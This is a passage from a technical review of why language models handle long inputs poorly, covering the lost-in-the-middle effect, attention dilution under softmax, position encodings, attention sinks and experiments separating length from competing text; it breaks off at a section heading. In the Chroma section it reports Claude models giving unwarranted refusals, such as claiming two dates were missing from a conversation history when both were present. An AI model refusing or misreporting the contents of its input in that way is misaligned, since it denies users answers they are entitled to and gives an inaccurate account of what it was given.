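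At the other extreme, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a retrieval check with targets at fixed positions, where the score was 30 out of 30 at every length up to 28K tokens. The check may be too easy to reveal a weakness.

The U-shaped pattern doesn't always hold on very long inputs either. *HELMET* (2024) tested models available at the time on inputs of up to 128K tokens. They generally did best with evidence near the end, and on long inputs they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start.

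### Causal masks and residual connections

One group of theories explains the U by the transformer's design. In each layer, the causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A residual connection then adds the token's previous value back in, so the layer updates the token instead of replacing it.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, March 2026) works out what these two features do before any training. With random weights, no key matches a query better than another on average, so each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. With four tokens and two layers, token 1 goes into all four tokens' averages in the first layer, while token 4 goes only into its own. The second layer averages those averages. The table gives each token's share of influence on the final token, calculated from Chowdhury's model. In the second row, each layer's output is an equal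 mix of the average and the token's old value.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| With residual connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The mask favours the start, and the residual connection gives the last token a direct route to the output. For long prompts and $H$ layers of attention alone, Chowdhury derives the influence at relative position $x$, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

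$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, the curve is flat. With two or more, it rises without limit towards the start, and residual connections add a spike at $x = 1$.

The proof covers a simplified network without feed-forward layers or normalization. Chowdhury tested its prediction on an untrained 24-layer network, Qwen2-0.5B, with 2,048 tokens, by measuring how strongly small changes in each input token affect the final state. The predicted and measured curves had a rank correlation of 0.99. After training, the measured curve was still U-shaped, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points had grown from about 100 to about 1,000.

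Chowdhury acknowledges that this influence does not measure answer accuracy. The two could differ widely, because large current models answer about equally well wherever the evidence sits in the test by Li and colleagues. Nobody has yet measured both together in such a model.

Chowdhury nevertheless calls the effect "a structural inevitability of deep autoregressive transformers", a stronger claim than the mathematics of trained networks supports. In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (July 2026), Huan and Yuan dropped the assumption of random weights and split the sensitivity to each position into a part that travels through residual connections, a part that travels through attention, and a local part.

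Huan and Yuan prove that the mask can amplify early positions and that residual connections can preserve an existing bias towards the end, but that neither guarantees a U shape by itself. The outcome also depends on the weights, the data and how the model reads out its answer. Huan and Yuan give conditions that guarantee a U shape, though one could also arise without them, and their experiments are simulations, not tests of a deployed model. Their result is compatible with Chowdhury's, because a network can start with a U shape and lose it in training.

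*Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) provides some evidence about the role of attention. It compares a 2.8-billion-parameter transformer with two state-space models of similar size, which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending back to it. Each prompt had ten passages. The transformer scored 5.2 points higher with evidence at the start than in the middle, while the state-space models had no such advantage. All three did better with evidence at the end, by 7.5 to 10.5 points.

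That supports an attention-based explanation for the start advantage, but prompt layout mattered as much. On 200 questions, stating the question both before and after the passages gave a state-space model a start advantage of 10.3 points. A different template cut the transformer's start advantage from 7.0 points to 0.5. Behera and colleagues call their results exploratory.

### Position encodings

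Without a position encoding, attention scores don't depend on word order, so models add one. Many encodings give distant tokens less weight, which could explain why text near the question is easier for the model to use.

In *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon* (2026), Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi built this decay into a toy model, using mathematics from the physics of many interacting particles. Each token is a point on a circle, and earlier tokens move it with a pull that weakens with distance. The answer is the vocabulary item closest to the last token's final position. They prove that accuracy is U-shaped in the position of the source token, with a single lowest point. The theorem requires independent random tokens, some decay with distance, and a limit on the number of layers relative to the strength of the pull. They did not test trained models.

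Both theories attribute the start advantage to early tokens feeding into many later ones. They disagree on the end advantage, which Chowdhury attributes to residual connections and Duerinckx and colleagues attribute to distance decay. Chowdhury found that removing the position encoding from the untrained network changed nothing, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because that encoding has no effect on average attention until training gives queries and keys some structure.

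Most current models encode position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate faster than others. Once a pair has made several full turns between two tokens, it no longer shows how far apart they are, much as a clock's second hand can't show how many hours have passed. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with common settings, about 53 of 64 pairs still carry a distance signal at 100 tokens, but only about 30 do at 32K.

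Researchers tested whether distance matters by renumbering the positions of text that seemed irrelevant. This made the evidence count as closer to the question without moving any words. On NoLiMa, accuracy averaged over contexts of 4K to 32K tokens rose by 9 to 18 points for four small models. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, accuracy changed by one point or less.

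The method also blurs the order of the irrelevant text, so the gain on NoLiMa may come partly from weaker competition from that text. A loss that depends only on distance, and grows with it, cannot produce a U-shaped curve, because the start of the prompt would be the worst place for evidence. Such a loss fits the HELMET results better than the 2023 results.

### Training data

The third explanation is that models learn where to look. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposed that training on long inputs had not taught models that any position can hold crucial information. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on synthetic questions whose answers depended on segments of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in 4K to 32K tokens of text, and reported that this largely overcame the problem.

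*LongCrafter* (2026) has the strongest evidence for this explanation, because it compares training sets on the same base models. After training on its data, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B found the evidence with almost perfect accuracy at all five tested positions among 20 passages. With other training sets, accuracy declined as the evidence moved later, to about 71% for one Llama version and 40% for one Qwen version. Their weakest position was the last, where the residual-connection theory predicts an advantage. Training can therefore reverse the effect of position as well as nearly remove it.

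More long-text training also helps at a larger scale. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Hunyuan-A13B, an 80-billion-parameter Tencent model, on 200 billion more tokens to extend its window from 32K to 64K. Three-quarters of the data were documents longer than 32K tokens. They planted a sentence in long text and measured perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct answer.

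In inputs of 16K to 64K tokens, perplexity was especially high when the sentence the model had to retrieve was 30% to 80% of the way through. This difference shrank substantially with further training. Accuracy on the same task reached 100% after 50 billion training tokens, but perplexity kept improving until about 150 billion. A model can therefore score perfectly on an easy retrieval test and still be less confident when the evidence is in the middle.

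Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, does not seem to cause the U-shaped curve. Liu and colleagues found the curve in MPT-30B, another open model, both before and after tuning. Tuning reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4.

### Why this is not attention dilution

"Lost in the middle" is the claim that, at a fixed context length, models use evidence in the middle less well than evidence near the start or end, whereas attention dilution is the claim that they use evidence at every position less well as the context grows. A model could have either problem without the other.

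Chowdhury's simplified network has both. If the prompt grows from four tokens to eight, the first token's share of influence falls from 0.26 to 0.15, the last token's from 0.39 to 0.32, and the lowest share from 0.16 to 0.07. Every position loses, and the middle loses most in proportion. The result of Duerinckx and colleagues separates the two effects in one formula:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx c + \frac{k}{N}\,S(x)$$

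Here $c$ is the score of a random guess, $k$ is a constant, $N$ is the number of tokens and $S(x)$ is the U-shaped effect of position. Moving the evidence changes $S$, and adding tokens shrinks the second term. A trained reader's attention can favour evidence much more strongly than this toy model allows, so its score need not follow the $1/N$ factor.

The 2023 scores suggest that the loss from adding passages depends on where the evidence sits. When the context grew from 10 to 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 3.5 points with the evidence first and 10.5 at its weakest position, but gained 1.2 with the evidence last. Claude-1.3 also held steady with the evidence last. The two open models lost 3 to 6 points even then, so length or the extra competing text may have hurt them independently of position.

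Liang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of added text. They kept 16K tokens between the planted sentence and the question and lengthened only the text before the sentence. This moved the sentence proportionally closer to the end, where a U-shaped curve predicts better results. But before the extra training, the model became less certain of the answer as the text grew. After training, the amount of earlier text made little difference. Dilution, unlike position, could explain the loss of certainty before training.

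The amount of attention a position receives also doesn't reliably predict accuracy there. Many transformers put a large share of their attention on the first token, regardless of what it is, a pattern called the attention sink. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained four models of about a million parameters each and found that the size of the sink varied independently of the difference in recall between early and late evidence. Results from models this small are weak evidence about commercial ones, but they are a reason to measure sink size and recall differences separately.

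### Adding chunks moves the evidence

Increasing the retrieval budget changes both the length of the context and the position of the evidence. Many systems order chunks by relevance, best first, and put the question at the end, so each increase puts more text between the best chunk and the question.

The table of GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores shows that the effect of adding passages can depend on whether they come before or after the evidence. With the answer in tenth place, the first ten passages were the same in all three prompts, and the longer prompts added weaker passages after them. Accuracy fell from 62.5% to 54.1% and then 50.5%. When the same number of passages were added before the evidence instead, so that it stayed last, accuracy was 62.5%, 63.1% and 63.7%.

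The best order can also change with the number of passages. With ten passages, Claude-1.3 did better with the answer first than last (63.1% against 59.7% in the version with the longer window). With 30, putting the answer first no longer helped (59.1% against 60.0%). As passages were added, MPT-30B-Instruct went from scoring about the same in both positions to scoring 2.5 points higher with the answer last. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LongChat did better with the answer first throughout.

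As the retrieval budget grows, the evidence tends to sit closer to the start of the prompt relative to the prompt's length. In the Databricks sweep, the first 61 chunks held more than four-fifths of the FinanceBench evidence that the retriever found with 253 chunks. If the chunks were in rank order, that evidence was in the first quarter of the longest prompt, at least 98,000 tokens before the question. That position suits a model that does much better with evidence near the start, but the models in HELMET often did worse with evidence there than in the middle.

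The position of the question also matters. The Databricks prompt for Natural Questions began with the question, so best-first order kept the top chunk beside it at every budget. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test in which models fill blanks in long texts, omissions were more common where the relevant passage was farther away. Moving the instructions reduced omissions at the affected position.

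Any experiment that changes the number of passages can confound quantity with position. In one test reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a model recalled all the planted targets 25% of the time when there were four, but 85% of the time when there were eight. The program had put more targets near the end in the eight-target test. The researchers discarded the result and fixed the positions.

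Liu and colleagues suggest moving relevant passages towards the start or supplying fewer passages. Their findings don't imply that the middle of a long prompt should be cut. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that text that is hard to use may still hold the answer, and removing it makes the answer impossible to find. Sorting by relevance also has a drawback, because it breaks up the original text, as the comparison by Laitenberger and colleagues showed.

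## How could attention spread thin over a long input?

Because a head's attention weights add up to one, each added token takes some weight from the evidence, wherever the evidence sits. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) say softmax "always leaks", unlike entmax, a substitute that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. But the dilution argument works only if the evidence loses a lot of weight at realistic input lengths and that loss changes what the model writes.

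### One evidence token among many others

Take one head, one evidence token and $N$ other tokens. Suppose the others all have the same score and the evidence token scores higher by a margin $m$. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the common score can be zero. Each of the other tokens then adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator, and the evidence token's share is

$$a = \frac{e^m}{e^m + N}$$

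With a margin of 8.29, $e^m$ is about 4,000. The share is 50% when $N$ is 4,000 and 11% (4,000/36,000) when $N$ is 32,000. Keeping the share at 50% when $N$ is 32,000 requires a margin of 10.37, or 2.08 more. Each doubling of the context raises the required margin by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

A head does not meet this modest requirement automatically, because the trained weights that produce the scores are the same at every prompt length. The margin grows with the prompt only if the model has learned to make it depend on length.

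Competing text reduces the evidence's share of attention far more per token than neutral text does. At $N = 4{,}000$, one rival with the same score as the evidence cuts that share from 50% to 33%, as much as 4,000 more neutral tokens would. A rival that scores one point lower still has the same effect as about 1,500 neutral tokens. The number of neutral tokens needed to match one equal rival grows with the margin, reaching 32,000 for a head with a margin of 10.37. A very sharp head is therefore almost unaffected by added neutral text, but a single equal rival can still take half the evidence's weight.

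Evidence usually spans several tokens, which increases its total share of the attention weight. Five evidence tokens, each with a margin of 8.29, would together hold 38% of the weight at $N = 32{,}000$, compared with 11% for one.

### The strongest of many rivals

Scores in a real prompt vary, and a longer prompt has more chances to include an unusually high one. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the largest of $N$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Its exact average is about 3.6 standard deviations at 4,000 tokens and 4.1 at 32,000. The formula gives higher values at these sizes (4.07 and 4.55) but nearly the same increase. The margin must therefore grow with length just to keep the evidence's score above the highest of the others.

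Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, turn this into a ceiling on accuracy. They assume that the evidence score has an upper limit and that the model falls back to some base accuracy $a_0$ whenever the evidence gets too little attention. Then

$$A_N \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)^{N}$$

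Here $b$ is the highest rival score that still leaves the evidence with enough attention, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rivals' scores, and $\Phi(b/\sigma)$ is the probability that one rival stays below $b$. Raising that probability to the power $N$ gives the probability that all $N$ rivals do. If $b$ is four standard deviations and the base accuracy is zero, the ceiling is 88% at 4,000 rivals and 36% at 32,000. Raising $b$ to about 4.5 standard deviations would bring the ceiling at 32,000 rivals back to 88%.

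The theorem considers only the strongest rival, but the combined weight of all the others usually matters more, even under the same assumptions. With a standard deviation of 1, the average rival adds about 1.65 to the denominator instead of 1, so a 50% share requires a margin of about 8.8 at 4,000 tokens and 10.9 at 32,000. Matching the strongest rival requires only about half that margin. The two requirements are equal when the standard deviation reaches about 4. If a head's scores vary less than that, the rivals' combined weight is a bigger problem than any single rival, unless the prompt contains text that resembles the evidence, as retrieved prompts often do.

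Ghaffari and colleagues checked the bell-shape assumption in two open models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B. They hid a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 sentences and added up the attention on each sentence. Neither model's scores were bell-shaped, and at 100 sentences they were not independent either. Llama's largest standardized score still grew roughly as the $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ formula predicts. It was 2.29, 2.63 and 2.96 at the three lengths, against predictions of 2.45, 2.80 and 3.04. The exact average maximum for independent bell-shaped scores would be 1.87, 2.25 and 2.51, so Llama's strongest competing sentences scored somewhat higher than chance alone would produce. Gemma's largest score rose from 2.31 to 4.18 and then fell to 3.02. The prompts were short and only Llama roughly followed the formula, so these results are weak support for extending the rule to 32,000 tokens.

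Their test of finished answers is smaller still. They hid a fact among 100, 300, 500 or 1,000 sentences, mostly from a novel, along with several decoys that gave other values in the same phrasing. GPT-4o answered all ten trials correctly at 100 sentences and eight of ten at each longer length. All six wrong answers were decoy values. If length made no difference, all six errors would still fall among the 30 longer trials about 15% of the time.

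The shape of the accuracy curve also does not fit the theorem easily. Accuracy stayed flat from 300 to 1,000 sentences, and the fitted curve needs a floor of 78%, much higher than guessing among several values would achieve. The theorem counts only decoys that seriously compete, so a constant number of them would explain the plateau, but that would mean the added sentences were mostly harmless. Ghaffari and colleagues call the fit exploratory and acknowledge that they did not observe attention.

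### What the theory of softmax proves

Chiang and Cholak (2022) derived the formula for the evidence share in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, before the debate about retrieval. They used a toy task in which a transformer decides whether a string of zeros and ones begins with a one. Only the first symbol matters, so the model has to attend to one position among $n$.

In one transformer, built by hand, the other symbols add nothing to the output. It answers correctly at any length, although its confidence falls towards 50% as the string grows. In a second version the other symbols do add something, and the answer is reliable only if the margin exceeds $\ln(n-1)$. Dilution can therefore cause errors when the other symbols contribute to the output, and otherwise only lowers confidence.

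Chiang and Cholak then trained small transformers on strings of at most 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000. None was perfect, and the model trained on the shortest strings did hardly better than guessing. The shorter the training strings, the less weight the model put on the first symbol of the test strings. Their explanation is that training makes the margin only large enough for the lengths in the training data.

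This gives a reason for the margin to stay fixed, which the dilution argument depends on, but it also limits the argument. A model trained extensively on 32K inputs should have learned margins that work at that length. Consistent with this, Liang and colleagues found that further training on long documents nearly removed the loss of certainty that came with added text.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a head never exceeds $\delta$, no token in an input of $n$ tokens can receive more than $e^{\delta}/n$ of the weight. They also show that every head in a standard transformer has such a limit, because the model reads from a finite vocabulary. Every head that attends to the whole prompt must therefore eventually spread its attention thin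 as the prompt grows, an effect they call dispersion.

The length at which this happens grows exponentially with $\delta$. They measured $\delta$ in Google's Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code. In Gemma 2B it averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across heads. In Gemma 7B it averaged 5.82 and reached 32.74. The next table applies the formula for one evidence token to Gemma 2B's average and largest $\delta$, and to the two margins from the worked example.

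| Margin | Source | $N$ = 4,000 | $N$ = 32,000 | $N$ = 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 | Average gap, Gemma 2B | 6.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 8.29 | Worked example | 50% | 11% | 3% |
| 10.37 | Worked example | 89% | 50% | 20% |
| 14.78 | Widest gap, Gemma 2B | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95% |

The Gemma rows are best cases, because a head's top score exceeds a typical token's score by less than the gap between its highest and lowest scores. Even so, an average head cannot concentrate on one token at 4,000 tokens. The sharpest head is barely affected at 128,000, and for the sharpest head in Gemma 7B the theorem has no practical consequence at any length in use. If an answer depends on heads this sharp, neutral text should do little harm. However, the widest gaps may come from heads that score the first token very highly, and those heads would not help to find evidence.

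Veličković and colleagues also trained a single attention head to pick the largest of up to 16 numbers. Its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 numbers, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, where guessing would give 10%. This drop combines dilution from having more items with competition from closer values. The numbers are random values between 0 and 1, so the average gap between the largest and second largest shrinks from about 0.06 in a list of 16 to 0.00006 in a list of 16,384.

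Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, found evidence that models benefit from sharper attention at longer lengths. Nakanishi trained a model of 162 million parameters on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens and let it learn a separate multiplier for the attention scores at each length. The learned multipliers grew with the logarithm of the length. Multiplying scores by something proportional to $\ln n$ makes $e^m$ grow as a power of $n$, which can keep pace with the growing number of competing tokens. This suggests that thinning attention hurts performance in training, at least for a small model on short inputs. Standard softmax has no such multiplier, so Nakanishi proposes adding one.

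### The "attention budget"

Some people who build AI agents make a looser version of the argument. Anthropic used the phrase "attention budget" in a 2025 post on context engineering, the practice of choosing what goes into a model's context. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*, the reasoning is that every token relates to every other, so $n$ tokens have about $n^2$ relationships, which strain a limited budget.

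Each head's attention budget is fixed because its weights add up to one. But every head has a separate budget for each token it processes, so the total grows with the text and does not run out. The $n^2$ relationships among a prompt's $n$ tokens determine how much computation the prompt needs, but each head uses at most $n$ weights when the model writes its next token.

A head's average attention weight is always one divided by the number of tokens, or about 1/32,000 in a 32K prompt. This is true whether the head spreads its attention evenly or puts 99% of it on the evidence, so only the distribution of the weights can show dilution.

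### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a head's surplus weight when no other token is relevant. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), as quoted by Rizwan and colleagues, reports that the first token of a 15-billion-parameter model received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

Researchers disagree about what attention sinks are for. Rizwan and colleagues describe two views, that a sink is an empty place to put unneeded attention and that the model stores information there for later use. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) supports a mixture of the two. Many heads that send attention to the sink seem dispensable, yet removing the first token can badly damage a model that relies on it. The causes of sinks also vary between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that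 disrupting any one of three components in that early OpenAI model weakened, moved or removed the sink, but other models have sinks without some of those components.

Some newer models have a dedicated slot for surplus attention, with mixed success. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested one modelled on OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The slot absorbed much of the surplus in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the final design omits the slot. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports a similar limit in DeepSeek-V4 and adds that punctuation can act as a local sink.

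Sinks complicate the dilution argument because they change the denominator. If the sink contributes $S$, the evidence share becomes

$$a = \frac{e^m}{e^m + S + N}$$

With the same margin of 8.29 and $S = 36{,}000$, the sink holds about 82% of the weight at $N = 4{,}000$. The evidence share falls from 9.1% at 4,000 tokens to 5.6% at 32,000. It starts much lower than in a head without a sink, but it falls by less than half over this range, compared with more than three-quarters in the other head.

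A sink token typically adds little to the head's output, so the output depends mainly on the balance between the evidence and the ordinary text. That balance goes from 1:1 to 1:8 with or without the sink, so the sink does not protect the evidence. A small or stable attention share can therefore make dilution look worse or milder than it is, and a measurement of dilution should also compare attention to the evidence with attention to the rest of the text, excluding the sink.

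### Many heads, many layers

The formula describes a single head, but in a full model, one head that focuses sharply on the evidence may be enough to carry it forward, even if most heads spread their attention across the prompt. Some heads also attend to only part of the prompt. Gemma 3, for instance, alternates layers that attend to the whole prompt with layers that attend to a sliding window of recent tokens. In the sliding-window layers, $N$ stops growing once the window is full.

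Later layers can also recover a weak signal. Chiang and Cholak show that layer normalization, which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard size, can in principle amplify a faint trace of the evidence into a confident answer at any input length. This holds exactly only if a small stabilizing constant in the normalization is zero. Real models set it slightly above zero, so the effect weakens as inputs get longer.

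Veličković and colleagues also concede that residual connections can carry a token's information intact past a layer whose attention has dispersed. But they argue that the final token must still collect that information through some attention head, and that all such heads eventually disperse. Dispersion in one layer may also narrow the gaps between attention scores in the next, which would speed up dispersion. Their theorem does not give the input length at which dispersion begins to affect a trained model's answers.

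Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* that individual attention heads in their small retrieval model ranked the right document first much more often than the model named it. The heads also did this less often as the collection grew.

### What the argument predicts

For a head with a fixed margin, the formula gives a prediction that researchers can test directly:

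$$\ln \frac{a}{1-a} = m - \ln N$$

With neutral filler, the left side plotted against $\ln N$ should be a straight line with a slope of −1. A flat line would mean the margin grows fast enough to offset the added text. A slope steeper than −1 would mean the margin is shrinking or some of the filler competes with the evidence. Attention sinks would flatten the line, so the denominator should exclude them.

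The formula also predicts that most of the loss comes early. With a margin of 8.29, the share falls from 50% to 33% between 4K and 8K tokens, but only from 12.5% to 11.1% between 28K and 32K. This fits poorly with the drop at 32K that Qian and colleagues attributed to attention dilution, because their models' scores were rising over the lengths where the share would have fallen fastest. Rising recall could have hidden the earlier loss, in which case attention had been thinning since 4K.

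A threshold could also produce a late drop. If a model needs at least 10% of a head's attention on the evidence, a margin of 8.29 is enough with up to 36,000 other tokens but not with more. The drop would be abrupt only if most questions had similar margins. Ghaffari and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions that need two documents was flat from 4K to 32K tokens and lower from 128K onward. A threshold would explain that, but so would training that covered 32K inputs better than 128K ones.

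Measuring attention could refute the dilution argument, which accuracy curves cannot do. If answers get worse while the evidence keeps its share of attention in the heads that carry it, something else is causing the errors. If that share collapses but the answers stay correct, dilution occurs but does no harm over that range of context lengths. If researchers raise the share directly, without changing the prompt, and the answers do not improve, the falling share was a side effect of whatever caused the errors.

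## Is it length itself or competing text that does the harm?

Added text can make an answer worse because of its length or because it resembles the evidence, and the softmax formula allows for both. Researchers have tried to separate the two causes by keeping the evidence fixed and changing the text around it. Competing text causes most of the harm when a model only has to find a stated fact, but unrelated text often lowers accuracy too when the model has to reason about what it has read.

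### The case for length

The best-known argument that length itself does the harm is *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, by Du, Tian and colleagues. They used four tasks: adding three numbers from a list of 50, school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (HumanEval). They put the body of each problem at the start of the prompt and the final question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of other text in between.

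In separate runs, Du and colleagues asked the models to recite each problem word for word. Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of MMLU questions without error, both with no added text and with 30,000 tokens of essays. Its accuracy in answering the same questions fell from 63.2% to 39.0% when the essays were added. The model could evidently still find the questions but used them less well. Recital got worse in some other cases, so "perfect retrieval" is only roughly true.

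Because essays might distract a model, the team also replaced them with whitespace. They then moved the whitespace in front of the problem so that the problem stayed next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler so the model could not attend to it. The position numbers still counted the masked tokens, so the question appeared to come 30,000 tokens after the problem. The table gives the points of accuracy lost at 30,000 tokens.

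| Model and task | Score with no filler | Essays | Whitespace between | Whitespace in front | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, adding numbers | 96.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 87.8 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral 7B, adding numbers | 68.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
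| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 70.6 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 54.1 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B, HumanEval | 34.8 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

The strongest evidence that length itself does harm is Llama's loss on MMLU, which was about 20 points with every filler. On the other tasks, the filler mattered a lot. Llama lost 85 points on the adding task when the filler was essays, but 20 when it was whitespace in front of the problem. With essays, it had already lost 59 points by 7,500 tokens.

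In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model had to find x3, given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. It calculated that x2 was 100, but then answered that x3 could not be found because x2 was unknown.

The team ran each experiment once. Mistral's GSM8K score with no filler was 70.6 in one set of runs and 64.2 in another, so differences of a few points may be noise. Larger models of the time had much smaller losses. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and at most 3.1 on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K and lost at most 3.9 elsewhere.

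### Chroma's *Context Rot*

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) did a lot to popularize the idea that models get worse as inputs grow. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if customers believe that long prompts work badly. The report covers 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

In its main test, Chroma hid one sentence in a collection of essays or research papers and asked a question about it, at eight input lengths and 11 positions. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar to the question. Chroma argues that this isolates the effect of length, because the sentence and the question stay the same while only irrelevant text is added.

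That argument doesn't account for how Chroma chose the sentences. It found the most common themes in each collection, such as writing advice in the essays, and wrote sentences that would blend in with them. A longer prompt from the essays therefore contains more writing advice as well as more tokens. Chroma checked that the collection held no other answer to the question, but related text can compete for attention even if it doesn't answer the question.

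Two of its other experiments show that content matters at a fixed length. For the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", Chroma wrote four distractors, including one about advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it further. Shuffling the sentences of the surrounding text raised accuracy across the 18 models without changing the prompt's length.

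Chroma's most practical experiment used 306 questions about past conversations with a chat assistant. Each model received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or an extract of the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the extract. But the extract removes length, competing conversations and the need to search all at once, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the gap. For Claude models, some of the gap came from unwarranted refusals. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, responded that two dates were missing from the history when both were there.

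### Neutral filler and rival codes

Liu's secret-code experiment compares the two kinds of text at the same length. Liu divides the probability that the model gives the correct code in a short prompt by that probability in the longer one, and defines loss as the natural logarithm of this ratio. A loss of 0.69 means the probability has halved.

With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 up to 32K tokens, and its median loss never exceeded 0.006. Three of the other four models behaved the same way up to 4K, but OLMo-2-1B's accuracy was already 0.91 at 2K. With competing statements, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8K to 32K tokens. Its median loss at 32K was 4.76, which means the correct code had become over 100 times less likely.

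Almost all of this loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. At lengths up to 2K, prompts without such a statement lost 0.02 to 0.34 on average, depending on the model, even though they were full of sentences about the codes of other things. Prompts with at least one such statement lost 1.38 to 3.24.

The design has a serious weakness here. A rival has the same form as the evidence, so if the prompt has two codes for the river, nothing in it shows which is right. The best any model can do is assign each code equal probability, which gives an average loss of $\ln(n+1)$ with $n$ rivals. The table compares this minimum, which is not from Liu's paper, with the losses Liu reports for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2K tokens.

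| Rival codes for the river | Measured loss | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

About half the loss was therefore unavoidable. The share is larger in long prompts because the number of rivals grew with length. At 32K, prompts averaged 50.5 rivals, and the minimum loss is about 3.9, compared with the measured 4.76. The experiment shows that contradictions ruin answers, which matters to anyone whose documents exist in several versions. It shows much less about passages that resemble the evidence without contradicting it. Every prompt of 4K tokens or more contained a rival, so Liu could not measure the effect of resemblance alone at those lengths.

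Ghaffari and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller test. They kept the number of surrounding sentences at 50 and replaced generic ones with decoys that were easy to confuse with the evidence. A few decoys caused most of the loss in accuracy. When all 50 were decoys, the model failed all 15 trials.

### How well attention predicts the loss

Liu also provides the most direct test so far of whether attention dilution is associated with wrong answers. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the evidence's attention share explained 35 to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of prompt length explained 2 to 8%. The evidence's attention share was 0.51 to 0.77 in the short prompts and 0.17 to 0.31 with competing filler.

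These figures come from prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, a range too narrow for length to have much effect. But two models tested on prompts of 8K to 32K tokens showed the same contrast. Attention share explained about a third of the variance, while length explained 2 to 3%.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, loss stayed near zero until the share of attention on the evidence fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. The model could therefore lose about half of that attention with little effect on the answer. This supports the idea that dilution matters only past a threshold, though the threshold differed between models.

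Low attention predicts the errors but may not cause them. Liu acknowledges this limit, since the study did not change the attention share directly. In prompts without rival codes, attention share explained only 2 to 10% of the variance, so it mostly distinguished prompts with contradictions from prompts without them. A model given several codes for one river would divide its attention among them even if something else caused its wrong answer.

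### Why masking and whitespace are poor tests of length

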